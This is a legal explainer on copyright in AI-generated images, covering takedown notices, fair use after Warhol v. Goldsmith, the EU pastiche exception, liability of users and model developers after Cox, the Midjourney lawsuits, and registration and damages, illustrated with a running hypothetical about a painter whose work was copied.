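A copier can do the most immediate damage by sending a website a takedown notice. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, a website can avoid liability for what its users post if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains. The website doesn't have to decide who is right, so if the man sends a notice saying that Lind's painting infringes picture A, the website's safest course is to remove the painting.

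GitHub, which benefits from these rules, says it processes hundreds of takedowns a month and also receives thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices. In November 2026, a musician was fighting a company founded in 2025 that claimed the copyright in his five-year-old recording. He complained that he couldn't reach a human being. *AI-Powered Copyright Hell* (Koebler, 2026) links to the story, whose headline calls the company an "AI content mill".

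Lind can send a counter-notice, swearing that she believes the removal was a mistake and agreeing to let a court hear the dispute. The website must then restore the painting after 10 to 14 business days unless the man sues her. That is a long time if the painting disappears in the week she is selling prints. But if he sues, he has to persuade a court that he owns something in picture A and that Lind copied it. If picture A is an American work, he must also apply for registration before suing and explain to the Copyright Office how he made it. Her dated sketches and any earlier post of the painting would probably end the case.

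Under Section 512(f), a person who knowingly makes an important false statement in a notice is liable for damages and legal fees. In 2015 a California court awarded about $25,000 against a man who had used a bogus notice to get a student journalist's blog post removed. The man never appeared in court to defend himself.

Such awards are rare because the sender's belief matters more than whether the notice was accurate. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if it is unreasonable. A user might escape liability for a notice against a painter if his prompt produced a near copy of a painting he had never seen and he honestly thought the picture was his. The man who uploaded *The Last Ferry* would find it harder to claim such a belief, because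 he knows which picture came first.

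## Fair use, parody and pastiche as defences for a near copy

Lind may prove that the man copied *The Last Ferry*, and that picture A takes most of her protected expression, and still lose. In the United States he can argue that what he did with the picture was fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of suitable purposes, and lists four factors for judges to weigh together:

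1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of that work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

### The factors applied to an output

Most of the debate about AI and fair use has been about training, where a developer can say that it copied millions of pictures to build a tool with many uses. The man can't say that, because he made one picture from another, and as the defendant he has to show that his use was fair.

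The nature of the work favours Lind, because a painting from imagination is closer to what copyright is meant to protect than a factual work like a telephone directory, though judges rarely give this factor much weight. The amount taken also favours her, because picture A keeps nearly all of *The Last Ferry*, and this would still be true if picture A were only one corner of a huge mural.

To assess the effect on the market, a judge considers lost sales and lost licence fees, including fees for the kinds of adaptation that artists normally license. The judge also asks what would happen if many people did what the defendant did. That was harder to imagine with human copyists, but thousands of people with an image model could do it within days. The argument that AI could have generated something similar anyway failed in *Vedros*, the case about the photograph of a dog on a scale.

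Lawyers argue most about the purpose of the use. For years defendants said that their use was "transformative", often meaning only that they had given the original a new look or message. That argument has been much weaker since the US Supreme Court decided *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* in 2023.

### Warhol's portrait of Prince

In 1981 Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use one of the photographs as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made the illustration and then, without Goldsmith's knowledge, 15 more pictures from the same photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher, Condé Nast, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of them, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a tribute issue, without paying or crediting Goldsmith.

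The Court considered only the purpose factor and only the 2016 licence, and sided with Goldsmith by seven votes to two. The majority wrote, "Both are portraits of Prince used in magazines to illustrate stories about Prince" (quoted in The Art Newspaper, 2023). Goldsmith worked in that market herself, and *People* had paid her $1,000 to use a Prince photograph in its own tribute. The shared purpose and the commercial licence together counted against fair use, "absent some other justification for copying" (quoted in The New Republic).

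The Foundation argued that Warhol gave the picture a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon, and so commented on celebrity. The majority accepted that a new meaning can be relevant, but not that it is enough by itself. A film of a novel nearly always adds meaning, and the novelist still has the right to license it. If any new style or message excused copying, little would remain of an artist's right to control derivative works. The majority contrasted *Orange Prince* with Warhol's soup cans, which took a label designed to sell soup and used it to comment on consumer goods. *Orange Prince* did not comment on Goldsmith's photograph, and the Foundation gave no other good reason for using it.

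Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought the majority had missed what Warhol did. She argued that no editor would treat the photograph and the silkscreen as interchangeable, and that artists have always built on earlier work. Her argument depends on how much the later artist contributed, so it supports Warhol much more strongly than someone who types "make it a watercolour".

A seller of AI pictures therefore can't rely on a change of style. If the man sells picture A as a poster, or a hotel hangs it in the lobby instead of buying a print from Lind, his picture serves the same purpose as hers. But the Court ruled only on a particular use of Warhol's work. The TMCA's *Supreme Court’s Warhol Decision Transforms Law of Fair Use* notes that the majority expressed no opinion on the creation, display or sale of Warhol's originals. So showing picture A on a slide in a lecture about image models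 might be fair use, while printing it on a cushion might not.

### Parody and satire

*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) gives an example of a good justification. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the publisher refused. The group released its parody anyway, taking Orbison's opening line and bass riff and turning his daydream about a passing woman into crude jokes. The Supreme Court disagreed with an appeals court that had treated the parody's commercial purpose as close to decisive against the group.

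The Court reasoned that a parodist has to borrow from the original because the original is what the parody is about. Satire uses a work to make fun of something else, so the satirist needs another reason for taking that work in particular. A parodist may also take the most memorable part so that people recognise the target. If a cruel parody makes people stop wanting the original, the owner has no copyright claim for that loss, just as with a bad review. Copyright is concerned with people who buy the parody instead of the original. The Court sent the case back without declaring 2 Live Crew the winner, for a closer look at how much of the riff they had used and at the market for ordinary rap versions of the song.

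Jeff Koons had lost on the same distinction two years earlier. He said that his puppy sculpture mocked a sentimental, mass-produced culture, but the Second Circuit saw no comment on Art Rogers's photograph itself.

### Three uses of one near copy

Suppose the man does three things with picture A. He keeps a copy on his computer to study how well Lind's composition works when the colours change. He sells prints of it for $40. He also posts it online with a caption about the government's plan to cancel ferries to the islands.

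| Factor | Private study | Sold print | Satirical post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning, with no sale | Decoration, for money, like Lind's own prints | Comment, but not on her painting |
| Nature of her work | Favours Lind | Favours Lind | Favours Lind |
| Amount taken | Nearly all, which studying a composition may require | Nearly all | Nearly all, more than the joke needs |
| Market | Little effect | Replaces her sales | Small, unless the picture spreads without the caption |
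| Likely result | Fair | Not fair | Doubtful |

The private study is the easiest to defend. American law has no general exception for private copying, but in *Sony v. Universal* (1984) the Supreme Court held that recording whole television programmes at home to watch later was fair use. The man's defence would be weaker if he printed picture A and hung it over the sofa, because he would then have a free substitute for buying the print.

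The post is a harder case. He could have made the point about ferries with a photograph of an empty quay, and *Campbell* gives him no right to use Lind's painting just because it is convenient. In his favour, the post is political comment, he earns nothing from it, and few people would take it in place of a print. His chances would be much better if he made fun of the painting instead, say by labelling the fog, the birdcage and the lonely green window as a recipe for instant melancholy, because he would then need her composition to make the joke. He still wouldn't need the blue coat and the extra gulls, which look more like an attempt to disguise a copy.

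### What courts and the Copyright Office have decided

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether an AI-generated image was fair use. Judge Wu left the question open in *Alcon v. Tesla*, the case over the *Blade Runner 2049* still. The court in *Vedros* rejected fair use, but that case involved a copied file. In *Sedlik*, the jury accepted fair use only for posts that showed the Miles Davis photograph itself, and did not have to decide whether the tattoo was fair use.

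The third part of the US Copyright Office's AI report, released in May 2025, covers training and doesn't bind judges. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, the Office thinks that training on a large and varied dataset can often be transformative, but is less likely to be if the developer trains the model to generate outputs that are substantially similar to the originals or compete directly with them. Authors Guild's *US Copyright Office AI Report Part 3* explains that the Office also took from *Warhol* the point that even a transformative use can infringe if it serves the original's purpose and could replace it in the market. That reasoning fits a near copy on sale even better than it fits training, because a buyer can hang the copy instead of the original.

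Infringing outputs can also weaken a developer's defence of its training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on purchased books was fair use, but wrote that the authors would have had "a different case" if users had seen infringing outputs. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, even prompts designed to extract the books got no more than 50 words from the model. Munich's regional court distinguished both cases on 31 July in a ruling against the music company Suno (LG München I, 2026). It applied American fair use law because Suno had trained its model in the United States. Given a song's lyrics, title and genre but no melody, Suno's program had produced recordings substantially similar to well-known songs such as "Forever Young". Suno argued that such outputs were very rare and did not change the purpose of its training. The court considered them serious and central to this dispute, and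 also held it against Suno that it had bypassed YouTube's download protection. GEMA, the rights society that sued, had entered one prompt 176 times, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary users get such results. A German trial court can't bind American judges, but an artist who obtains near copies of her pictures from a model could make the same argument against its developer.

### Pastiche in the European Union

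EU law has a list of exceptions to copyright rather than an open-ended defence like fair use. One exception covers caricature, parody and pastiche. Few people paid attention to pastiche until a dispute over two seconds of drumming reached the Court of Justice for the second time.

The German band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. Twenty years later the producer Moses Pelham looped a two-second rhythm from it under Sabrina Setlur's rap song "Nur mir". Kraftwerk's founders sued, and the case was still going on when Germany introduced a pastiche exception on 7 June 2021. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked what "pastiche" meant.

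The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified the scope of the pastiche exception on 14 April 2026, in the second *Pelham* case (C-590/23). *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (CJEU, 2026) explains that a pastiche evokes one or more existing works and is noticeably different from them. It uses some of their characteristic protected elements to engage with them in an artistic or creative dialogue that people can recognise as such. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The exception doesn't cover every creative reuse, and it excludes plagiarism and concealed imitation.

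It is enough that someone familiar with the earlier work would recognise the pastiche, whatever the user intended. In TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche*, the law academic Andres Guadamuz thinks this removes a standard objection to applying the exception to AI pictures, which is that a model can't intend to pay tribute to anyone. He expects the definition to cover much of what image models produce.

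Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 3 September 2026 that the Kraftwerk sample was a lawful pastiche, according to *Kraftwerk sample acceptable as pastiche, German court rules* (Clarke-Williams, 2026). The ruling covers only the period since the 2021 reform. *Kraftwerk sample saga heads to next chapter after German copyright ruling* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the band may still get damages for the years before the reform.

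British law has a pastiche exception in nearly the same words. British judges don't have to follow *Pelham*, but Guadamuz expects them to find it persuasive because they have little guidance of their own. Stability AI planned to rely on the exception against Getty, but Mishcon de Reya's *The pastiche exception in copyright law* notes that the defence was no longer at issue once Getty dropped its claim over outputs.

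### Restyling a known work

A picture that shares only a style with an artist's work needs no defence in Europe or any other jurisdiction compared here. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026) notes that the pastiche exception must allow some use of protected elements, because otherwise it would have no effect. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, discusses the Studio Ghibli imitations that people made with ChatGPT in 2025. A family photograph redrawn in Ghibli's style probably takes nothing the studio owns. The exception becomes relevant when the picture also includes one of the studio's characters.

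Suppose someone has an editing model redraw David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* as a nineteenth-century Japanese woodblock print, leaving the diving board, the low house and the palm trees in place. The new picture evokes the painting, looks noticeably different and uses its protected composition, so the outcome depends on whether viewers can recognise a dialogue with the painting. If the splash has become Hokusai's great wave, anyone who knows the painting can see a joke about two ways of drawing water. But if the model has only added black outlines and flat colour, there is little to recognise beyond Hockney's painting in a new style. The user will call it a tribute, and the Court's definition does little to help a national judge tell a tribute from a decoration. I expect judges to disagree about such pictures for years.

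The three-step test may also settle many of the commercial cases. It allows EU exceptions only in certain special cases, and only where the use does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. The Court did not mention the test in *Pelham*, but Migliore expects it to become the main limit on AI pastiche, especially where outputs replace originals in the market. A woodblock *Splash* sold as a poster could fail the test for much the same reason that *Orange Prince* failed at the US Supreme Court.

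European law is more generous to satirists in that a parody doesn't have to be about the work it evokes. The Court of Justice held in *Deckmyn* (2014) that a parody must be humorous or mocking and noticeably different from that work. The man could therefore use Lind's painting to complain about ferry cuts, but his difficulty would be that picture A barely differs from the original. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* points out that pastiche now includes humorous engagement too, so it is unclear what parody covers that pastiche doesn't.

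The pastiche defence won't protect picture A either. With its recoloured coat and extra gulls, it is close to the concealed imitation that the Court excluded, and the man's signature makes that worse. A memorised output fails as well, even if the user has never heard of the artist, because, as TechnoLlama puts it, "Memorisation is not dialogue." Picture B has a real chance of qualifying as pastiche. Lind painted a woman leaving with her back to the viewer, and in B she stands on the quay and looks straight out, as if she had come back or had never gone. Someone who knows *The Last Ferry* could take that as a reply to it. A caption naming Lind would not replace her permission, but it would help the man here by showing that he borrowed openly.

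## Who is liable for an infringing output and what the artist can obtain

If Lind proves that picture A infringes *The Last Ferry* and no defence applies, she still needs a defendant who can pay her or take the picture down. She could sue the man who made it, a café chain that prints it on its menus, the company that runs the image model, or a website that offers a model fine-tuned on her paintings. Under American law, a direct infringer does something that section 106 reserves for the copyright owner, and a secondary infringer is liable for what a direct infringer did.

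### The user and the business

The man is the easiest to hold liable, because he copied the painting when he uploaded it and displayed the result when he posted it. Collecting from him may be harder, since he may be anonymous, abroad or short of money. If he is anonymous, Section 512(h) lets Lind ask a court clerk for a subpoena that requires the website to identify him.

The café chain also infringes by printing and distributing the picture, even if its designer swore that the work was original. It may be able to recover its losses from the designer, or from an AI company that has promised to cover such claims. Microsoft has made that promise to commercial customers since 2023, provided they use its built-in filters.

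A business can be liable for copying it never saw. Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2025) describes a case in which Disney hired an effects company, DD3, that used Rearden's facial-capture software without permission. A jury found Disney liable, awarded $250,658 in damages, and put the profits from the infringement at $345,098. The trial judge overturned the verdict, ruling that Rearden hadn't shown that Disney had the practical ability to supervise DD3's infringing conduct, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. A publisher that reviews its designer's drafts every week could face the same argument over a painting the designer uploaded.

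### Who makes the copy?

The company that runs the model usually has more money than the user, and it will argue that the user made the picture. Courts require "volitional conduct" for direct infringement, meaning that the defendant must have caused the copying and not merely owned the machine. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let its customers record programmes on its servers. The Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, much like someone using a shop's photocopier. The judges noted that the company had more control over its video-on-demand service, where it chose the individual programmes. Justice Antonin Scalia drew the same contrast in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014).

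The developer of an image model has more control over what users get than the owner of a photocopier, but less than a video-on-demand service. It doesn't choose which picture a user gets, but it chose the training data and built the program that generates it.

Liability ought to depend on who supplied the expression. The man supplied nearly everything in picture A, and the service did roughly what a photocopier does. The woman who typed "lighthouse in a storm, woodcut" supplied an idea, and the model generated the print. Treating her as the only maker would mean that she copied a picture she had never seen and that the company that trained the model on it copied nothing. A request for Spider-Man eating a sandwich is harder, because the user asked for the character and the model could already draw him. A court could hold both the user and the company liable.

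If the user alone is treated as the maker of the copy, the developer avoids direct liability. It may also avoid secondary liability, which requires that someone has infringed directly. A user who keeps a picture for private study may have a fair use defence, and if that defence succeeds, there is no direct infringement on which to base the developer's secondary liability.

### From the video recorder to Cox

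Secondary liability comes in two forms. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement that it has the right and ability to stop, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. Contributory liability applies to those who intentionally help or encourage someone else to infringe.

The Supreme Court limited contributory liability in *Sony* (1984), a case about recording television at home. It held that Sony was not liable for customers who used its video recorders to infringe, because the recorders were capable of substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against a distributor of file-sharing software, even though the software also had lawful uses, because Grokster had encouraged infringement, for example by marketing to users of Napster, which was known for pirated music. Lower courts went further and held companies liable if they knew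 about an infringement and contributed materially to it.

*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* ended that broader rule on 25 March 2026. Record companies had notified Cox, an internet provider, about subscribers who repeatedly downloaded pirated music, and Cox kept many of them connected. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) reports that all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a provider that knows its customers are infringing is liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no good reason to rule out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

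*Cox* soon affected AI cases. In April 2025 Judge Stein had let newspapers pursue a contributory infringement claim over ChatGPT, citing more than 100 pages of example outputs (IPWatchdog, *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, 2025). After *Cox*, the *New York Times* dropped its contributory claim (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August Stein refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories, including one against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

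A contributory claim can still survive if it targets a specific feature. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a suit against the chip company NVIDIA, whose toolkit for building language models allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit was as general-purpose as Cox's internet service, but the judge let the claim continue because of the scripts.

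### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. Much of their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) consists of Midjourney's outputs next to pictures of the studios' characters. Many of the prompts named the character, such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX". The more damaging examples came from prompts that named no character, such as "Superhero fight scene", which produced Spider-Man. The scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen got Minions by asking for a "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls", and they got Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen* with the single word "screencap".

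The studios call Midjourney a "virtual vending machine" and say it copied their characters directly. In case the court decides that subscribers made the pictures, they also plead both forms of secondary liability. They point to Midjourney's public Explore page, which displays subscribers' pictures with the prompts that produced them. They add that Midjourney already blocks nudity and violence, so it could block their characters too. Both studios wrote to Midjourney before suing. Midjourney told Disney it was reviewing the letter and never replied to Universal.

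Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September 2025 over characters including Batman, Bugs Bunny, and Tom and Jerry. Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review's *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP* gives "classic comic book superhero battle" as one of the prompts. The court combined the cases in November. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that earlier suits against AI developers were mostly about training.

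### Why a character can have its own protection

Many of these outputs don't match any particular frame of a film. The studios can still sue because copyright can protect a character separately from any one image of it. The Ninth Circuit set out its test for protecting characters in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), which concerned a man who built and sold Batmobile replicas. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, with consistent traits, and be especially distinctive. The Batmobile qualified, although its design had changed over the years, because it was always a high-tech, bat-like car that Batman used to fight crime.

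The studios wrote their complaint to fit this test. They repeatedly say that their characters have "conceptual and physical qualities" that make them distinctive and immediately recognisable, and then list the details, down to the two strands of hair on Homer Simpson's head.

The test is hard to pass for a character that has appeared only a few times. In *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), Denise Daniels claimed that the film *Inside Out* had copied her Moodsters, five colour-coded creatures that each stood for an emotion. She lost, partly because their names and looks had changed from one version to the next. Lind would struggle for a different reason, because her woman with the birdcage has not appeared in a series of works through which people could come to recognise her. An illustrator who has drawn the same one-eared fox detective in a webcomic for six years has a much better chance. She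 could object to a picture of the fox even in a pose and setting she never drew, while Lind has to compare picture B with *The Last Ferry*.

### Midjourney's defences

In its *Defendant's Answer to Complaint* (2025), Midjourney argues that training a model on copyrighted works is a "quintessentially transformative" fair use. It blames users for the outputs, describing its tool as one that "assists with the creation of images only at the direction of its users" (quoted in Videomaker's *Midjourney responds to Disney and Universal's AI copyright lawsuit*). That description reasonably fits a prompt that asks for Yoda, but it doesn't explain how a user who typed "screencap" directed the tool to draw Elsa.

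Midjourney also says that the studios use AI themselves. According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), Midjourney found dozens of subscribers with Disney or Universal email addresses. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of their internal records on AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests (Law360, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). Midjourney asked for a review, arguing that if the studios train models on other people's work, the industry must regard the practice as fair use (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). This argument might help Midjourney defend its training, but it is much less relevant to a picture of Yoda, since a studio can use AI for its own films without licensing anyone to reproduce its characters.

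Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* lists the seven defences Midjourney pleads against Warner Bros. One is that the plaintiffs contributed to some of the images, and another is section 512's safe harbour for websites that host what their users post. The safe harbour defence looks weak because Midjourney's own program generated the pictures.

### The fight over Cox

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to throw out the contributory claim, arguing that *Cox* requires affirmative encouragement and that the studios haven't alleged any (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios replied in August that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney answered that the studios were relying on inferences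 and on the conduct of third parties (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

The Explore page is the studios' best evidence, because a gallery of Iron Man pictures shown with their prompts looks a lot like encouragement to infringe. Reddit posts by enthusiastic subscribers are much weaker evidence. The ignored letters and missing filters mostly show that Midjourney knew about the infringement and did nothing, which is no longer enough for contributory liability after *Cox*.

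Those facts still matter for vicarious liability, which requires that Midjourney could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it. An appeals court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability because its subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. Midjourney charges between $10 and $120 a month, and subscribers who pay more can make more pictures. Midjourney can argue that it charges the same for a picture of Yoda as for a picture of a cat. The studios say their characters attract people to the service, and they will need evidence from subscribers to prove it.

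Even if Midjourney wins this motion, the direct and vicarious claims will continue. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the latest order, from 29 September, requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train its models, from version 4 to version 8, into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. Judge Kronstadt had not decided the motion when PayAuthors posted its report on 17 October.

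### Getty in California and GEMA in Munich

Getty Images has done better in California than in London. On 23 April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let most of its case against Stability AI continue, including the copyright and trademark claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty alleges that Stability AI copied more than 12 million photographs to train its models. The judge decided only that Getty's allegations were sufficient, so the ruling doesn't settle who makes an output.

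In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's output, rejecting its argument that its users were responsible. GEMA had complained that simple prompts made ChatGPT return lyrics almost word for word. According to Morgan Lewis, the court inferred from the close match, and from how little the prompts contained, that the model had memorised the lyrics and recreated them itself. It held that the lyrics were reproduced both in the model and in the output. OpenAI has appealed, and in *Like Company v. Google* a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice who is legally responsible for AI output.

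The Munich reasoning applies very well to a memorised picture, but it would hardly help Lind in a claim against the company whose model made picture A, because the man put her painting into the program himself.

### Platforms that host fine-tuned models

The Hangzhou court held a platform liable for Ultraman add-ons that its users had shared. An American court would now have to apply *Cox*, and the result might depend on what the add-on was trained to make.

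An add-on trained on Lind's brushwork has plenty of lawful uses, such as painting market squares in her style. That should protect the host, unless the host promotes the add-on as a way to get free copies of her paintings. An add-on that draws one protected character is different, because nearly everything it makes will contain that character. Its uploader looks more like someone who tailored a tool to infringement. The host could still argue that its site as a whole is general-purpose. Lind or a studio would then cite the NVIDIA ruling, in which the court focused on one feature of a larger toolkit.

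A host that generates pictures on its own servers has a weaker position because it resembles Midjourney. A host that displays sample pictures next to each add-on may also have to remove any that infringe to keep its safe harbour.

### Registration and damages

An American artist usually can't sue until the Copyright Office has granted or refused registration. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that applying isn't enough. Owners of foreign works don't have to register before suing.

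The date of registration also determines what the artist can recover. Under section 412, she can get statutory damages and lawyers' fees only if she registered before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing the work. The rule applies to foreign artists too. Registration takes effect on the day the Copyright Office receives a complete application, so a delay in examining it doesn't affect her eligibility.

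An artist who meets the deadline can choose statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A judge can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that the copying was infringement, but a visible copyright notice on the original usually rules out this defense. Each work brings one award against the same defendant, even if a thousand outputs copy it. Courts also treat the parts of a compilation as one work, so copying all twelve pictures in a calendar may bring only one award.

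An artist who missed the deadline can recover her actual losses and the infringer's profits from the copying. For a single illustration, those sums are often small.

The registration deadline is hard to apply to AI. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that later copying of the same kind by the same infringer continues the earlier infringement. If a developer copied a drawing for training in 2023 and its model produced an infringing output in 2026, the developer might therefore argue that the artist's 2025 registration came too late. The artist could reply that making a new picture for a customer differs in kind from training. A user who first uploaded the drawing in 2026 could not make the developer's argument.

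A judge may order the loser to pay the winner's lawyers' fees, so an artist who sues over a picture like C could end up paying the other side's.

### Injunctions, takedowns and the Claims Board

For the studios, an order to stop may matter more than money. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, a hundred works would bring $15 million, or 5% of the $300 million that Midjourney reportedly took in during 2024. The studios want an injunction barring Midjourney from offering its service without measures to keep their characters out. Georgetown Law expects that such an order would force at least a temporary shutdown. To get an injunction from an American court, the copyright owner must show, among other things, that money would not repair the harm, and the judge also weighs the hardship to the defendant and the public interest. Lind would have a better chance with a narrow order against picture A.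 No order can recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

A takedown notice is quicker and free, and it doesn't require registration. It works best against a particular picture at a particular address. Sotomayor warned that *Cox* leaves internet providers little reason to keep following the takedown rules, because they no longer have much liability to avoid. Websites that display pictures themselves have more reason to be careful, but some may now take longer to respond. (Copiers can abuse the same system against artists.)

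The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal inside the Copyright Office, hears cases online for a $100 filing fee. An artist doesn't need a lawyer and can file a claim as soon as she has applied for registration. The Board can award up to $30,000 in a case. Statutory damages are limited to $15,000 per work if she registered in time, or $7,500 per work and $15,000 in total if she didn't. The Board can order someone to stop infringing only if that person agrees, and it can't hear claims against most people who live abroad. Its biggest weakness is that the other side can opt out within 60 days, after which the artist can pursue the claim only by suing in federal court.

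### The same drawing, registered early and late

Suppose an illustrator publishes a drawing of a heron on 10 January. On 1 June a gift shop uploads it, has a model change the sky, and sells 200 posters of the result at $30 each, for $6,000. Subtracting $2,200 in costs and the $800 licence fee the shop should have paid her leaves a profit of $3,000. Her actual damages are the $800 fee, so her damages and the shop's profit total $3,800. Assume a lawyer would charge $30,000 for a short federal case and the judge would set statutory damages at $10,000.

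| | Registered on 20 February | Registered on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Federal award | $10,000 in statutory damages | $3,800 in losses and profits |
| Lawyer's bill | $30,000, which the judge may make the shop pay | $30,000, which she pays |
| Result of suing | $10,000 ahead, or $20,000 behind if the judge refuses fees | $26,200 behind |
| Most she could get in statutory damages from the Claims Board, after the $100 fee | $14,900 | $7,400 |

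If she had first published the drawing on 10 May, she would have had until 10 August to register it, so registering on 1 July would have been early enough.

If the artist registered in February, the shop will probably offer to settle once it gets a letter from her lawyer, because it could lose $40,000 over posters that earned it $3,000. If she waited until July, her best plan is to get the online listing removed, send the shop a bill and file with the Board if it doesn't pay. But the shop may opt out of the Board's process, knowing that she would lose money by taking it to court.
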